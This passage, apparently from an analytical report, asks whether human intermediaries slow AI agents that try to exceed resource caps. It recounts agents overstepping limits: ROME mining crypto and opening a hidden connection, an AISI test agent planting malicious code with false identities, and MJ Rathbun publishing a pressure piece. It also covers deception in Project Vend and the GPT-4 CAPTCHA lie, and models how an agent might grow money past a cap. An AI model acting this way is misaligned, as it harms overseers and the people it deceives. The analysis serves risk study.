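METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study of four AI companies mentioned earlier, also examined whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

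This does not reverse the 2025 judgement. Agents can run without permission on a company's own computers, where they don't have to earn money or find anyone to rent them a server. METR also acknowledges that the exercise was limited, because any of the companies could have withdrawn without public notice and all could ask for redactions. Still, part of the case for friction depends on agents' incompetence, and the finding makes it harder to count on that lasting.

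Defenders of friction can answer that real caps can also fail the worst-case standard, as the overshoots and the gateway's default setting described earlier show. Taken literally, the standard would also rule out almost any contact between people and an agent. Some conceivable strategy might persuade even the director, so she could not safely read the agent's reports. Anyone who uses the standard has to say how capable the agent is, so the argument again depends on evidence.

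They can add that people already trust safeguards with known breaking points. Independent testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attack, and an owner can arrange for a guard to arrive sooner than that. Friction could work the same way if a museum knew how long a determined agent would need to find help and how quickly the director would hear of it. The comparison is fair, but it gives the leakage objection considerable support, because safes are rated by people trying to break them open, and friction would have to be rated using agents trying hard to get help. With a few hundred dollars at risk, the museum can sensibly go by typical behaviour, but a company whose agent might run beyond its control needs the harder test.

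### The agent may need no person at all

An agent does not always have to go through somebody, as the leakage objection has so far assumed. An incident during the training of ROME, an agent model built by an Alibaba-affiliated team, shows this. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins.

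The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, so the researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted chips from training to mining and, in one case, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. None of this was in its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

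Axios brought the case to wider notice in March 2026 with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, a headline that went further than the paper. *Let It Flow* describes a model acting beyond its permitted bounds, but its account of the incident does not mention any copy of the model leaving Alibaba's servers, any sum earned, or any purpose for the money. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, meaning that it served some other end, but the logs it describes are stronger evidence of what the agent did than of why. According to Axios, the researchers responded by tightening the model's restrictions and changing its training.

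No helper took part, so the incident is evidence about *d*, the direct digital gains around a cap, not about *h*. It also shows a weakness in limits that count only quantity. ROME mined on chips the team had already supplied for training, so it could have stayed within a cap on the number of chips while using them for something nobody had approved. In the museum example, the agent would stay within its 1,000 dollars of computing but spend some of it on mining instead of the ships' logs.

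The ROME case gives some support to the view that human intermediaries create friction. The most defensible version of that view compares agents that must work through people with agents that can exploit a digital gap, and ROME needed nobody's agreement before it started. If it had needed a person to supply the chips or set up the mining, that person could have refused or asked why. Mined coins may also be of little use until somebody accepts them as payment. Whether payments can be traced and stopped is a separate question.

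Even so, the incident gives only modest support to the idea that people notice what software misses. An automatic firewall raised the alarm, and the people who responded took it at first for an ordinary security problem. They later connected scattered alerts with the agent's own actions, which the firewall had not done, but by then the mining and the hidden connection had already happened.

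## What it costs an AI to hire people, and how long it takes

The model ROME did not have to hire anyone to mine cryptocurrency on its own training chips. If the friction argument is right, an agent that does have to hire people will find their help slow and expensive. It has been possible to test this against a real labour market since February 2026, when RentAHuman, the marketplace that Zhu and Cai describe, opened so that software could pay people for physical jobs such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop.

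A developer connects an agent to the site through its programming interface (API) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. The agent can then message a worker directly or choose among applicants (Becher 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The site holds the payment in escrow until the agent approves the worker's proof of the work, usually a photo. People can also post jobs through a form on the website.

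### What 303 listings show

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied the site almost as soon as it opened. Zhu and Cai's figures come from this preprint. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings, the oldest from 5 February. Each listing has a price per worker and a number of places. Some have one place and others have hundreds, for instance for people to follow a social media account. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total.

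The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how the poster connected. Based on these identifiers, 204 listings came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP, so software channels account for 99, about a third. The true share posted by software may be higher, because a program that operates a web browser looks like a person.

The median price was 25 dollars per worker, after Mehta and Deshkumar excluded two joke listings at around a million dollars each. Prices ranged from 1 dollar to 1,000 dollars, and more than a third of the listings were priced below 10 dollars. At 25 dollars a task, the museum's original 1,000 dollars would have paid for 40 tasks.

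The median listing drew 29 applications and the most popular drew 7,815, but very few applicants got the job. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places out of 12,049. Nine listings, mostly social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295. More than half of the listings were still open, and posters had cancelled another 50.

These results fit poorly with the usual friction argument, which assumes that willing people are scarce. Here, plenty of people applied, and most of the delay came afterwards, when someone or something on the hirer's side had to choose a worker, check the proof and release the money. That delay is still friction, but an agent that became better at choosing and checking could remove much of it without persuading more people to apply.

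Fewer workers may have been available for hire than had registered. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) cites a finding by the technology site Gizmodo that only a fraction of registered workers had connected the cryptocurrency wallet then required for payment. Many had probably signed up out of curiosity.

Each listing also has a field for the type of poster, which read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings. By Mehta and Deshkumar's count, those 300 included every listing that came through a software channel. A worker therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program was hiring. The listings also didn't explain what larger purpose a task served, so most workers would have been unwitting helpers.

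### What the listings asked people to do

To count the suspect jobs, Mehta and Deshkumar each labelled all 303 listings independently. They agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They sorted the abusive listings into six classes.

| What the poster wanted | Listings | Median advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened in bulk | 8 | $13 |
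| Someone to pose as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Checks on places, people or facts | 12 | $10 |
| Follows and comments on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups through referral links | 5 | $4 |

Several of these classes involve things that an agent under a resource cap may lack altogether. The referral listings asked people to register on financial platforms and pass the identity check for 3 to 5 dollars in cryptocurrency. The agent in the museum's case had no legal identity, and these posters offered less for one than for an hour of typing. It is unknown whether anyone accepted that price, but people did apply for comparable work. One account-opening job received 87 applications, and the job involving login codes received 79.

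Hiring people online for abusive work did not begin with AI. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abusive work in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site. They think the new development is that a program can recruit people on a public website without contacts in a criminal network.

Many of the jobs posted by software were harmless or just odd. An account called "Clawdia" posted a job for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 that day. Another, called "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a programming tool. If an agent did post those seven, it was subcontracting its own work, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. The museum's agent would be doing something similar if it paid a student to type out pages.

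### How much weight the study can bear

Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that people can post through the software channels too, and offer timing as further evidence. About 42 per cent of successive software-posted listings appeared within a minute of each other, against 17 per cent on the website, and one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. The timing is good evidence that the posting was automated, but little evidence of who made the decisions, because a person could have written every word of the listings and a short script to post them just as quickly.

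Some listings in the study told workers to send their results to an address beginning 127.0.0.1, which on any computer refers to that same computer. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that a program on the poster's machine was waiting for the answers, and it probably was. But a worker who used that address would have sent the answer to her own computer, so the instruction is also a sign of a mistake that nobody had caught.

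The 25-dollar figure is the median price for all the listings, though the paper's abstract reads as though it were the going rate for abuse. The medians for the abusive classes range from 1 dollar to 60. About one listing in seven quoted an hourly rate, and the overall median appears to mix these rates with fixed fees. The prices are also only advertised, and most of the jobs had not yet been assigned to anyone, so what people would accept could be higher or lower.

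Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. If workers had filled 295 of 12,049 places, the rate would be 2.4 per cent, but a table in the paper gives 0.8 per cent, or roughly 96 places. The text gives 50,953 applications, but the same table gives 29,953, which matches the sum of its three rows. One sentence describes the 295 as listings that were at least partly filled, but the paper's breakdown has only 85 listings marked as assigned, completed or partly filled. The six classes contain 35 listings, but the paper's test of screening rules counts 51 abusive ones.

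These discrepancies are too large to allow a precise success rate, but even the lowest count of applications and the highest count of filled places give about 100 applications for each place filled.

Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 recorded no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters were getting work out of applicants and then closing the listing without paying. One of them tested this by applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted his application or paid him. That is only one trial, and some of the 35 may have been test listings that nobody meant to fill. If the practice was common, 25 dollars overstates what help cost, because some of it was free. The practice would be hard to sustain, since applicants who are never paid presumably stop applying.

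57 per cent of the listings date from the site's first week of data, when journalists and hobbyists were trying it out. The software share fell to about 24 per cent after that week.

### What reporters found, and where the site stands now

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire for two days at 5 dollars an hour. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs. He got no reply about a 10-dollar task to listen to a podcast and post about it. Then an agent called Adi offered him 110 dollars to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He never did the job. According to the article, Rogers also found that human founders were closely managing the supposedly autonomous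 agents to publicize their companies.

Adi's messages illustrate the speed premise. Sending ten reminders is easy for software, but they did not make Rogers act any sooner, and he said they put him off.

The reporter in TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA* had no more success. Most of the listings seemed to come from people, only eight new ones appeared in 24 hours, and nobody accepted an application. According to Landes's *Rent-a-Human*, 30 people applied to collect a parcel in San Francisco for 40 dollars, yet Teletica reports that this simple errand went undone for days. Futurism reports that within a few weeks of the site's launch, its standard job was holding up a sign in public.

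The company's own claims are more favorable. Becher reports that its co-founder Patricia Tani told reporters people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, includes a claim of 500,000 users and 20,000 dollars in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. That revenue could have come entirely from subscriptions rather than hiring. Workers could pay 9.99 dollars a month for a verified account, and about 2,000 subscriptions would produce the whole sum.

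By late 2026 the site had many more profiles, but there was no clear sign of many more jobs. The profile count was about 590,000 in March, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put it at more than 776,000 in July. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* puts it above 800,000. The site's homepage, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, gives 787,000 but doesn't give the number of completed jobs. Clubic notes that the number of profiles doesn't show how many people have earned anything.

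Press reports from October 2026 do not suggest a boom either. *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (iProfesional, 2026) reports that the jobs are usually brief, and *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) calls the site's success symbolic for now.

The route behind the leakage objection exists, but few agents seem to use it. This is weaker support for friction than it might appear, because the shortage of jobs from agents mostly reflects what their owners want done, and owners who need a parcel collected already have couriers. It doesn't show how an agent with a strong reason to hire people would fare. Such an agent could also bypass RentAHuman and hire through a larger freelance site, or write to a student who had worked for the museum before.

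### An agent that had to manage its helpers

An agent that hires people still has to tell them what to do, and the best-known trial of this went badly. In Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and charged the agent by the hour.

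The staff did what was asked of them, and the agent caused most of the problems. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and told people to send payments to an account it had made up. It also claimed to have discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

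A second phase, later in 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the agent largely stopped having weeks of losses. It still made strange decisions about staff. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an Anthropic employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The friction in Project Vend therefore depended mostly on the agent's own competence, which improved between phases. The helpers also knew they were taking part in an experiment and corrected the agent's mistakes, whereas a hired stranger might have taken the money or walked off. The agent would probably have done worse with strangers, though current models can probably do more than it did.

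### When the price of help limits anything

Twenty-five dollars is cheap if the task brings in 100 and expensive if it brings in nothing. Let *w* be the cost of a task, *v* what it brings in when it succeeds, and *s* the probability that it succeeds. The agent pays *w* each time and gets back *sv* on average, so if it spends a whole budget *B* on such tasks, it can expect to end the round with

*B* × *sv*/*w*.

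The budget grows only if *sv* is greater than *w*, so the break-even success rate *s* is *w*/*v*. With *w* at 25 dollars and *v* at 100, that rate is 25 per cent. An agent with 1,000 dollars pays for 40 tasks. If half of them succeed, the round returns 2,000 dollars, and if a fifth succeed, it returns 800.

Anything that raises the cost raises the break-even rate. Clubic reports that RentAHuman adds 18 per cent to the client's bill, so a 25-dollar task costs 29.50 dollars and has to succeed 29.5 per cent of the time to break even. *w* also includes the agent's own running costs, such as the tokens it uses to read 29 applications and examine the photos.

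Escrow improves the agent's returns by letting it pay only for work that succeeds, whereas the calculation so far assumes that it also pays for failures. In the bad case above, the agent would pay for eight tasks instead of 40. It would spend 200 dollars, receive 800, and end the round with 1,600 dollars instead of 800. It would still lose money on failures that come to light after payment, such as a forged photograph or an account that the bank closes the next morning. Using the study's fill rate of 2.4 or 0.8 per cent as *s* would therefore be a mistake, because the hirer loses some time on an unfilled place but usually no money.

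If the museum's meter counts every dollar the agent pays out and stops it at $1,000, the agent cannot pay for a second round even if the first made a profit. Profits help it get past the cap only if they go somewhere the meter does not cover, such as an account in a helper's name. A cap on total spending is therefore stricter here than one based only on the account balance, because sales can top up the balance.

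Helpers often supply something other than money. The museum's agent has 60 dollars left, enough for two tasks at 29.50 each. If each task has an even chance of producing a month's use of a server worth 200 dollars, the agent will on average get 200 dollars' worth of computing for its 59. It has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one server, which would be enough to carry on with the ships' logs. But it can't use the server time to pay another helper unless it finds a buyer for it. It also has a 25 per cent chance of ending up with one dollar and no server. An agent that could pay for 40 tasks could rely on getting close to the average, but with only two the result depends heavily on chance.

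### How the length of a round sets the speed

A round starts when the agent posts its tasks and ends when it receives the proceeds. If each round takes *T* days and multiplies the budget by *g*, a starting budget of *B* becomes *B* × *g*^(*t*/*T*) after *t* days, provided nothing else changes.

In the favourable case, where each round doubles the money, an agent that starts with 1,000 dollars and has 28 days ends with 2,000 dollars if a round takes all 28 days, 16,000 if it takes a week, and about 268 billion if it takes a day. The price of help and the success rate are the same in all three cases. The premise that people are slow therefore matters a great deal for an agent that reinvests, and much less for one that asks for a single favour.

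Several days to a few weeks seems a reasonable guess for a whole round. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at the site on only one day, so they could not measure how long a round takes, and the other evidence is anecdotal. "Clawdia" requested its soft drink for the same day, while the parcel in San Francisco waited for days. Those times cover only the errand. The agent must then turn the result into money, which may involve waiting for a customer, a bank transfer or the end of a month, so posting jobs 28 seconds apart would hardly shorten the round.

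### Why returns do not stay constant

The 268 billion dollar figure is absurd because of the number of tasks it requires, not because daily rounds are impossible. On the last day, the agent would have to pay for more than five billion tasks. Long before then, tasks would stop being worth 100 dollars each, workers would ask for more than 25 dollars, and the share of tasks that succeeded would drop as the agent ran out of good applicants.

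A case in SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* shows how quickly *v* might fall. An agent called Pip was running on a platform where agents pay for their own computing from a budget of tokens and stop when the tokens run out. It had enough for about two and a half months. Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, looking for small paid jobs, and he ordered a two-page text about its experiences for 50 dollars. So an agent can extend its own budget by earning money from a stranger. But Shevlin studies the minds of machines and found the message charming. He is unlikely to want 40 such texts, and once messages like Pip's are common, the people who receive them will probably delete them.

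Pip did the writing itself, so the sale gives a figure for income but not for the cost of helpers. There is much less evidence on *v* than on *w*, because there are hundreds of advertised prices for human help but almost no records of what an agent gained by buying it. Until someone collects those records, arguing that help is cheap or expensive will settle very little.

The size of the market is another limit. An agent that doubled its money every week would need 5,120 tasks in its eighth week, nearly as many as Tani claimed for the whole of RentAHuman in its first five or six weeks. The agent would have to move to bigger marketplaces or find jobs that paid more, and either would involve work it was less used to managing.

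It is more realistic to assume that the number of good tasks is limited at any one time. Suppose there are 100 a week, each still costing 25 dollars, and half of them bring in 100 dollars each. The agent doubles its money in each of the first two weeks, to 4,000 dollars. After that it can use only 2,500 dollars a week, and gains another 2,500 each week. It has 9,000 dollars after four weeks, compared with 16,000 under constant returns, and 129,000 after a year. A large company might tolerate that, but for a museum that set a cap of 1,000 dollars, the cap would have failed completely, even though growth stopped compounding in the third week.

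With a success rate of 20 per cent and payment in advance, the same agent loses a fifth of what it spends in every round and has about 107 dollars left after ten. Cost does limit an agent in that situation, if it has to pay. The volunteer who rented a server for the museum's agent paid for it herself. When *w* is zero, the break-even success rate is also zero, and the agent can keep asking after any number of refusals, as long as nobody who refuses reports the request.

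## Whether an AI can talk people into helping

The museum's volunteer already cared about the ships' logs, so the agent only had to ask for her help. Most people it could write to have no such reason to help, so what it must offer them depends partly on how well it can persuade them. Experiments since 2025 have found AI systems very good at changing people's opinions. Asking someone to lend a login or open a bank account is asking for much more than a change of opinion, so these experiments don't show that AI systems could get that kind of help.

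### From a changed opinion to a risky favour

Persuasion can produce a changed opinion, a small payment, a favour that takes effort, or help that carries legal or personal risk. A volunteer might come to agree, without giving anything up, that the museum should spend more on its archive. She might give the project a few dollars, or spend an evening typing out pages. Or she might open a bank account in her own name, let software use it, and be responsible for whatever the software does with it.

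These outcomes do not always get harder in that order, because a busy person may find it easier to give five dollars than an evening. Risky help, such as the bank account, is different because, unlike with five dollars or an evening, the volunteer can't know how much she will give up before she agrees.

### Opinions and small gifts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people recruited online. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

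The AI systems moved opinions about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them 8.3 points, and 9.7 after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An agent may therefore lose some of its advantage when it emails a volunteer who doesn't read her messages right away. It is hard to say how much, because the experiment changed length and speed together, and an email can be any length.

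In the fourth experiment, participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. A control group chatted about something else. Compared with that group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

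The AI was therefore about three times as effective as the professionals, though the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything at all was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the rest of the AI's lead came from donors giving more. The share who gave is more relevant to an agent looking for helpers, because an agent that needs somebody to open an account only needs that person to agree. The threefold advantage therefore probably overstates how much better an AI would be at recruiting.

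When Hackenburg and colleagues invited participants back about four and a half months later and gave them another £1, neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on the new gift. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after five to ten months. Fading matters little if the volunteer has already typed out the pages, but it matters more if she has to keep paying for a server every month, because the agent may have to persuade her again.

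### Signatures, clicks and wrong answers

Changing someone's mind may do little to get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured both attitudes and actions. Each participant talked with an AI system for about seven minutes about a real petition, on a subject like nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

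A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are large, and a signature at least provides a person's name, which an agent cannot supply for itself. But signing a petition for trees is a much smaller commitment than putting one's name on a bank account.

The only measure of sustained effort was a deliberately dull task in the first experiment. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned 3 pence for the organization. Talking with the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, or about 7 pence. This small effect came partly from one petition, on child poverty, and was not statistically significant when that petition was excluded.

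The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, and found no significant correlation between opinion change and signatures in either. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that the conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, and mostly increased signatures among people who already supported it.

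An agent that selects sympathetic people can apparently talk them into acting on their sympathy. The experiments give much less reason to think that it can recruit people who are not already sympathetic.

All these favours served causes that many participants already liked. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a conflict of interest. People were paid for correct answers on a quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, or a person who was offered money to succeed. The model was better at steering people in both directions, and those it steered towards wrong answers earned less.

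The quiz and donation experiments are both weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. The people the quiz model beat had no special training, the canvassers' donors may have been glad to give, and nobody in either experiment could lose more than a small sum.

| Outcome | What the experiments measured | Effect of talking with the AI |
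|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | About 14 points |
| Small payment | Gift to charity out of a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence |
| Favour that costs effort | Signing a petition with name and email address | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points |
| Favour that costs effort | Clicks on a dull task, out of 100 | 2.3 clicks |
| Help that carries legal or personal risk | Nothing | Unknown |

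The last row is likely to stay empty, because researchers cannot ethically talk participants into crimes or serious debts. The existing evidence comes from incidents, which lack systematic sampling and a control group.

### Two maintainers who refused

Both of the best-documented incidents involve open-source software, which anyone may use and propose changes to. A maintainer reviews the proposals and decides which to accept, so an agent needs a maintainer's approval to get its code into the program.

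AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's July tests of several models on a simulated network. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the maintainers and created several false identities. Gooding, who summarizes AISI's technical report for the security firm Socket in *UK Cyber Test*, writes that the agent wrongly believed the simulated network would download the altered program.

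A GitHub user grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer. The agent then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code safe. The maintainer concluded that the code was malware and rejected it.

The maintainer would have been an unwitting helper. The agent asked him for a small favour, to approve what looked like a routine bug fix, but approving it would have put his reputation and his users at risk. Because the agent tried to hide that risk, his refusal is little evidence of whether people knowingly accept risks. It does show that a competent reviewer, warned by a stranger, noticed the attempt to hide the risk.

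AISI found such unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs and concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model providers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

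Five months earlier, an agent had openly tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says that an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the code faster, and that he closed the request as a matter of routine. The project requires the involvement of a human who understands the change, and it had reserved this task for beginners.

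The agent searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and published a long post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his territory. It replied to the rejection with a link to the post, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case on 12 February. The agent later apologized. Shambaugh did not accept the code, and the project afterwards decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

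The attack did persuade other people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post rather than to his account of the dispute. His estimate is an impression and not a survey result, but it fits the experiments. The agent changed some opinions among people with nothing at stake but failed to persuade the one person whose action it needed.

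It is uncertain how much of this the agent did by itself. Its operator came forward anonymously, claimed to have given it almost no supervision, and denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

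This kind of pressure is different from persuasion. The agent made refusing more unpleasant but gave Shambaugh no new reason to want its code. He had the support of his fellow maintainers and a written policy to point to, but he thinks the same attack would work today on "the right person". That is plausible, particularly if the target has a secret to protect or no colleagues to support them, but his own case cannot confirm it.

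Two refusals are too few to show that agents usually fail. Even if such attempts worked half the time, two in a row would be refused a quarter of the time. Successes are also harder to discover, since a maintainer who has accepted disguised malware may not know it. A post on the programmers' site DEV Community, titled in part *Rogue AI Agent Infiltrates Fedora Project*, reports a possible success. An agent using a Fedora developer's stolen login allegedly persuaded a maintainer to accept a questionable patch to the program that installs Fedora, a version of Linux. The post leaves the full scope of the agent's actions unclear, and it is much weaker evidence than AISI's report or Shambaugh's first-hand account. If it is right, the agent succeeded by using a real colleague's name, after an attempt with invented reviewers had failed.

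### Help from people who do not see the risk

Deception can make a risky request look like one that is easier to agree to. An early, often-cited example comes from tests OpenAI reported when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and he solved the puzzle.

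The model acted less independently in this episode than retellings often suggest, because a researcher operated the website on its behalf. The task was also an ordinary paid job with almost no risk to the worker, so the episode shows little about persuasion. It does show that the worker had a doubt, raised it with the only party available, and accepted a one-sentence lie that was not unusually eloquent.

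People have talked others into far worse acts by telephone, without any AI. From about 1992 to 2004, a caller posing as a police officer rang restaurants and shops across the United States and told managers that an employee was suspected of theft. In some 70 reported cases, in about 30 states, he persuaded people to detain and strip-search the employee. At a McDonald's in Kentucky in 2004, the call lasted more than three hours. When one employee refused to take part, the caller had the assistant manager find someone else. The hoax ended after another man refused and the assistant manager rang her own manager, whom the caller had claimed was on the other line. She later received a year's probation.

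These people helped a stranger without pay and at serious legal risk. The risk did not deter them because they believed that they were obeying the law. But most of the reported cases are calls that worked, and nobody knows how many managers hung up, so the success rate could have been one in two or one in 200.

In hospital experiments, the number of failed attempts is known. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose marked on an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do so when the researchers stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give it.

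So the person's situation can matter more than the caller's skill. A volunteer who can ask the museum's director whether a request is genuine is much safer than one who can ask only the agent. This partly supports the friction argument, because most people have somebody to ask. But it also means an agent does not need to be extraordinarily persuasive if it can pass for someone with authority and reach people who will not check.

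### Is slightly better persuasion enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on whether AI could gain power through persuasion, makes a more ambitious version of this argument. It starts from a conversation with a friend who thought that society would resist. The friend argued that there is something like an efficient market for power, and that people notice new tricks and adapt to them, whereas software stays vulnerable to the same attack until somebody fixes it.

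The essay replies that it is possible to gain enormous power mainly by working through other people, as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all did. An AI could do the same by choosing one or more people to act for it and backing whichever made progress. The essay accepts that luck played a part and that most people with such ambitions fail. But an AI could wait for years, as Lenin did, and spread its attempts across many people so that no single failure mattered. It might also need only a few well-placed supporters, such as the head of an AI company.

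To show that willing people exist, the essay points to what its readers call AI psychosis, in which users become so attached to a chatbot that they damage their own lives for it. That suggests a few people will make sacrifices at a chatbot's urging, but it doesn't show that they can do useful things. One reader commented that the people who would be most useful to an AI, such as engineers and security experts, seem unusually resistant to such attachments. Another thought that superhuman persuasion might come late, because evolution has long selected humans for persuasiveness. The experiments have since weakened that objection for text conversations with strangers, but not for cults or revolutions, which involve far more than text.

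The historical examples are the weakest part of the argument. They come from the tiny number of people who succeeded, so they show that taking power is possible but not how often attempts work. Each of those men also had to keep thousands of others cooperating, whereas the museum's agent needs only somebody with a credit card. The essay's title may well be right about that case.

Some groups push back faster than others. Matplotlib already had its rule about human involvement when MJ Rathbun arrived, because maintainers had seen a surge of poor contributions written with AI. This is the adaptation the friend had in mind, and it worked. The telephone hoaxes, by contrast, continued for about twelve years. In 2007 a Kentucky jury held McDonald's liable after hearing that the company knew of earlier calls and had not adequately warned its staff. Warnings spread faster among programmers who read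 the same websites than among restaurant managers in different states.

Adaptation also depends on people treating arguments differently once they know an AI made them. Hackenburg and colleagues call the evidence for this weak so far, since studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. They see access as a more practical barrier. An agent has to get through spam filters and login checks before it can persuade anyone, and few people outside a paid study will give a stranger 14 minutes of attention.

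### What a persuaded helper costs

Suppose a conversation costs the agent 10 cents and one person in 1,000 agrees to help. On average, the agent then spends $100 and gets 999 refusals for each helper, and anyone who refuses may report it. In general, if a conversation costs *c* and a fraction *q* of people agree, each helper costs *c*/*q* on average.

Ten cents is a reasonable figure. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, or perhaps 2,400 tokens. At 25 dollars per million tokens, writing them costs 6 cents, and reading the other person's messages adds to that. The rate of one in 1,000 is only an assumption, since nobody has measured how many people would take a legal risk at an AI's request.

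On these figures, persuading people may not be cheaper than hiring them. The median task on RentAHuman paid 25 dollars, so persuading people to do the same work for free saves money only if more than one in 250 agrees. The museum's agent, with 60 dollars left, could afford 600 conversations and would have about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. If only half of those who agree do what they promised, the cost per person who follows through doubles to 200 dollars.

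The cost falls steeply when people are sympathetic and the favour is small. In the second experiment, a conversation about a petition raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, so each extra signature took about five conversations and cost about 50 cents. In the donation experiment, a conversation cost roughly 8 pence and would have brought in 21.3 pence, so an agent that could keep the money would have made a profit.

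But these sums leave out the cost of getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of attention cost around £2, more than nine times what the AI added to the gift. An agent that had to pay that much for attention would lose money on every conversation.

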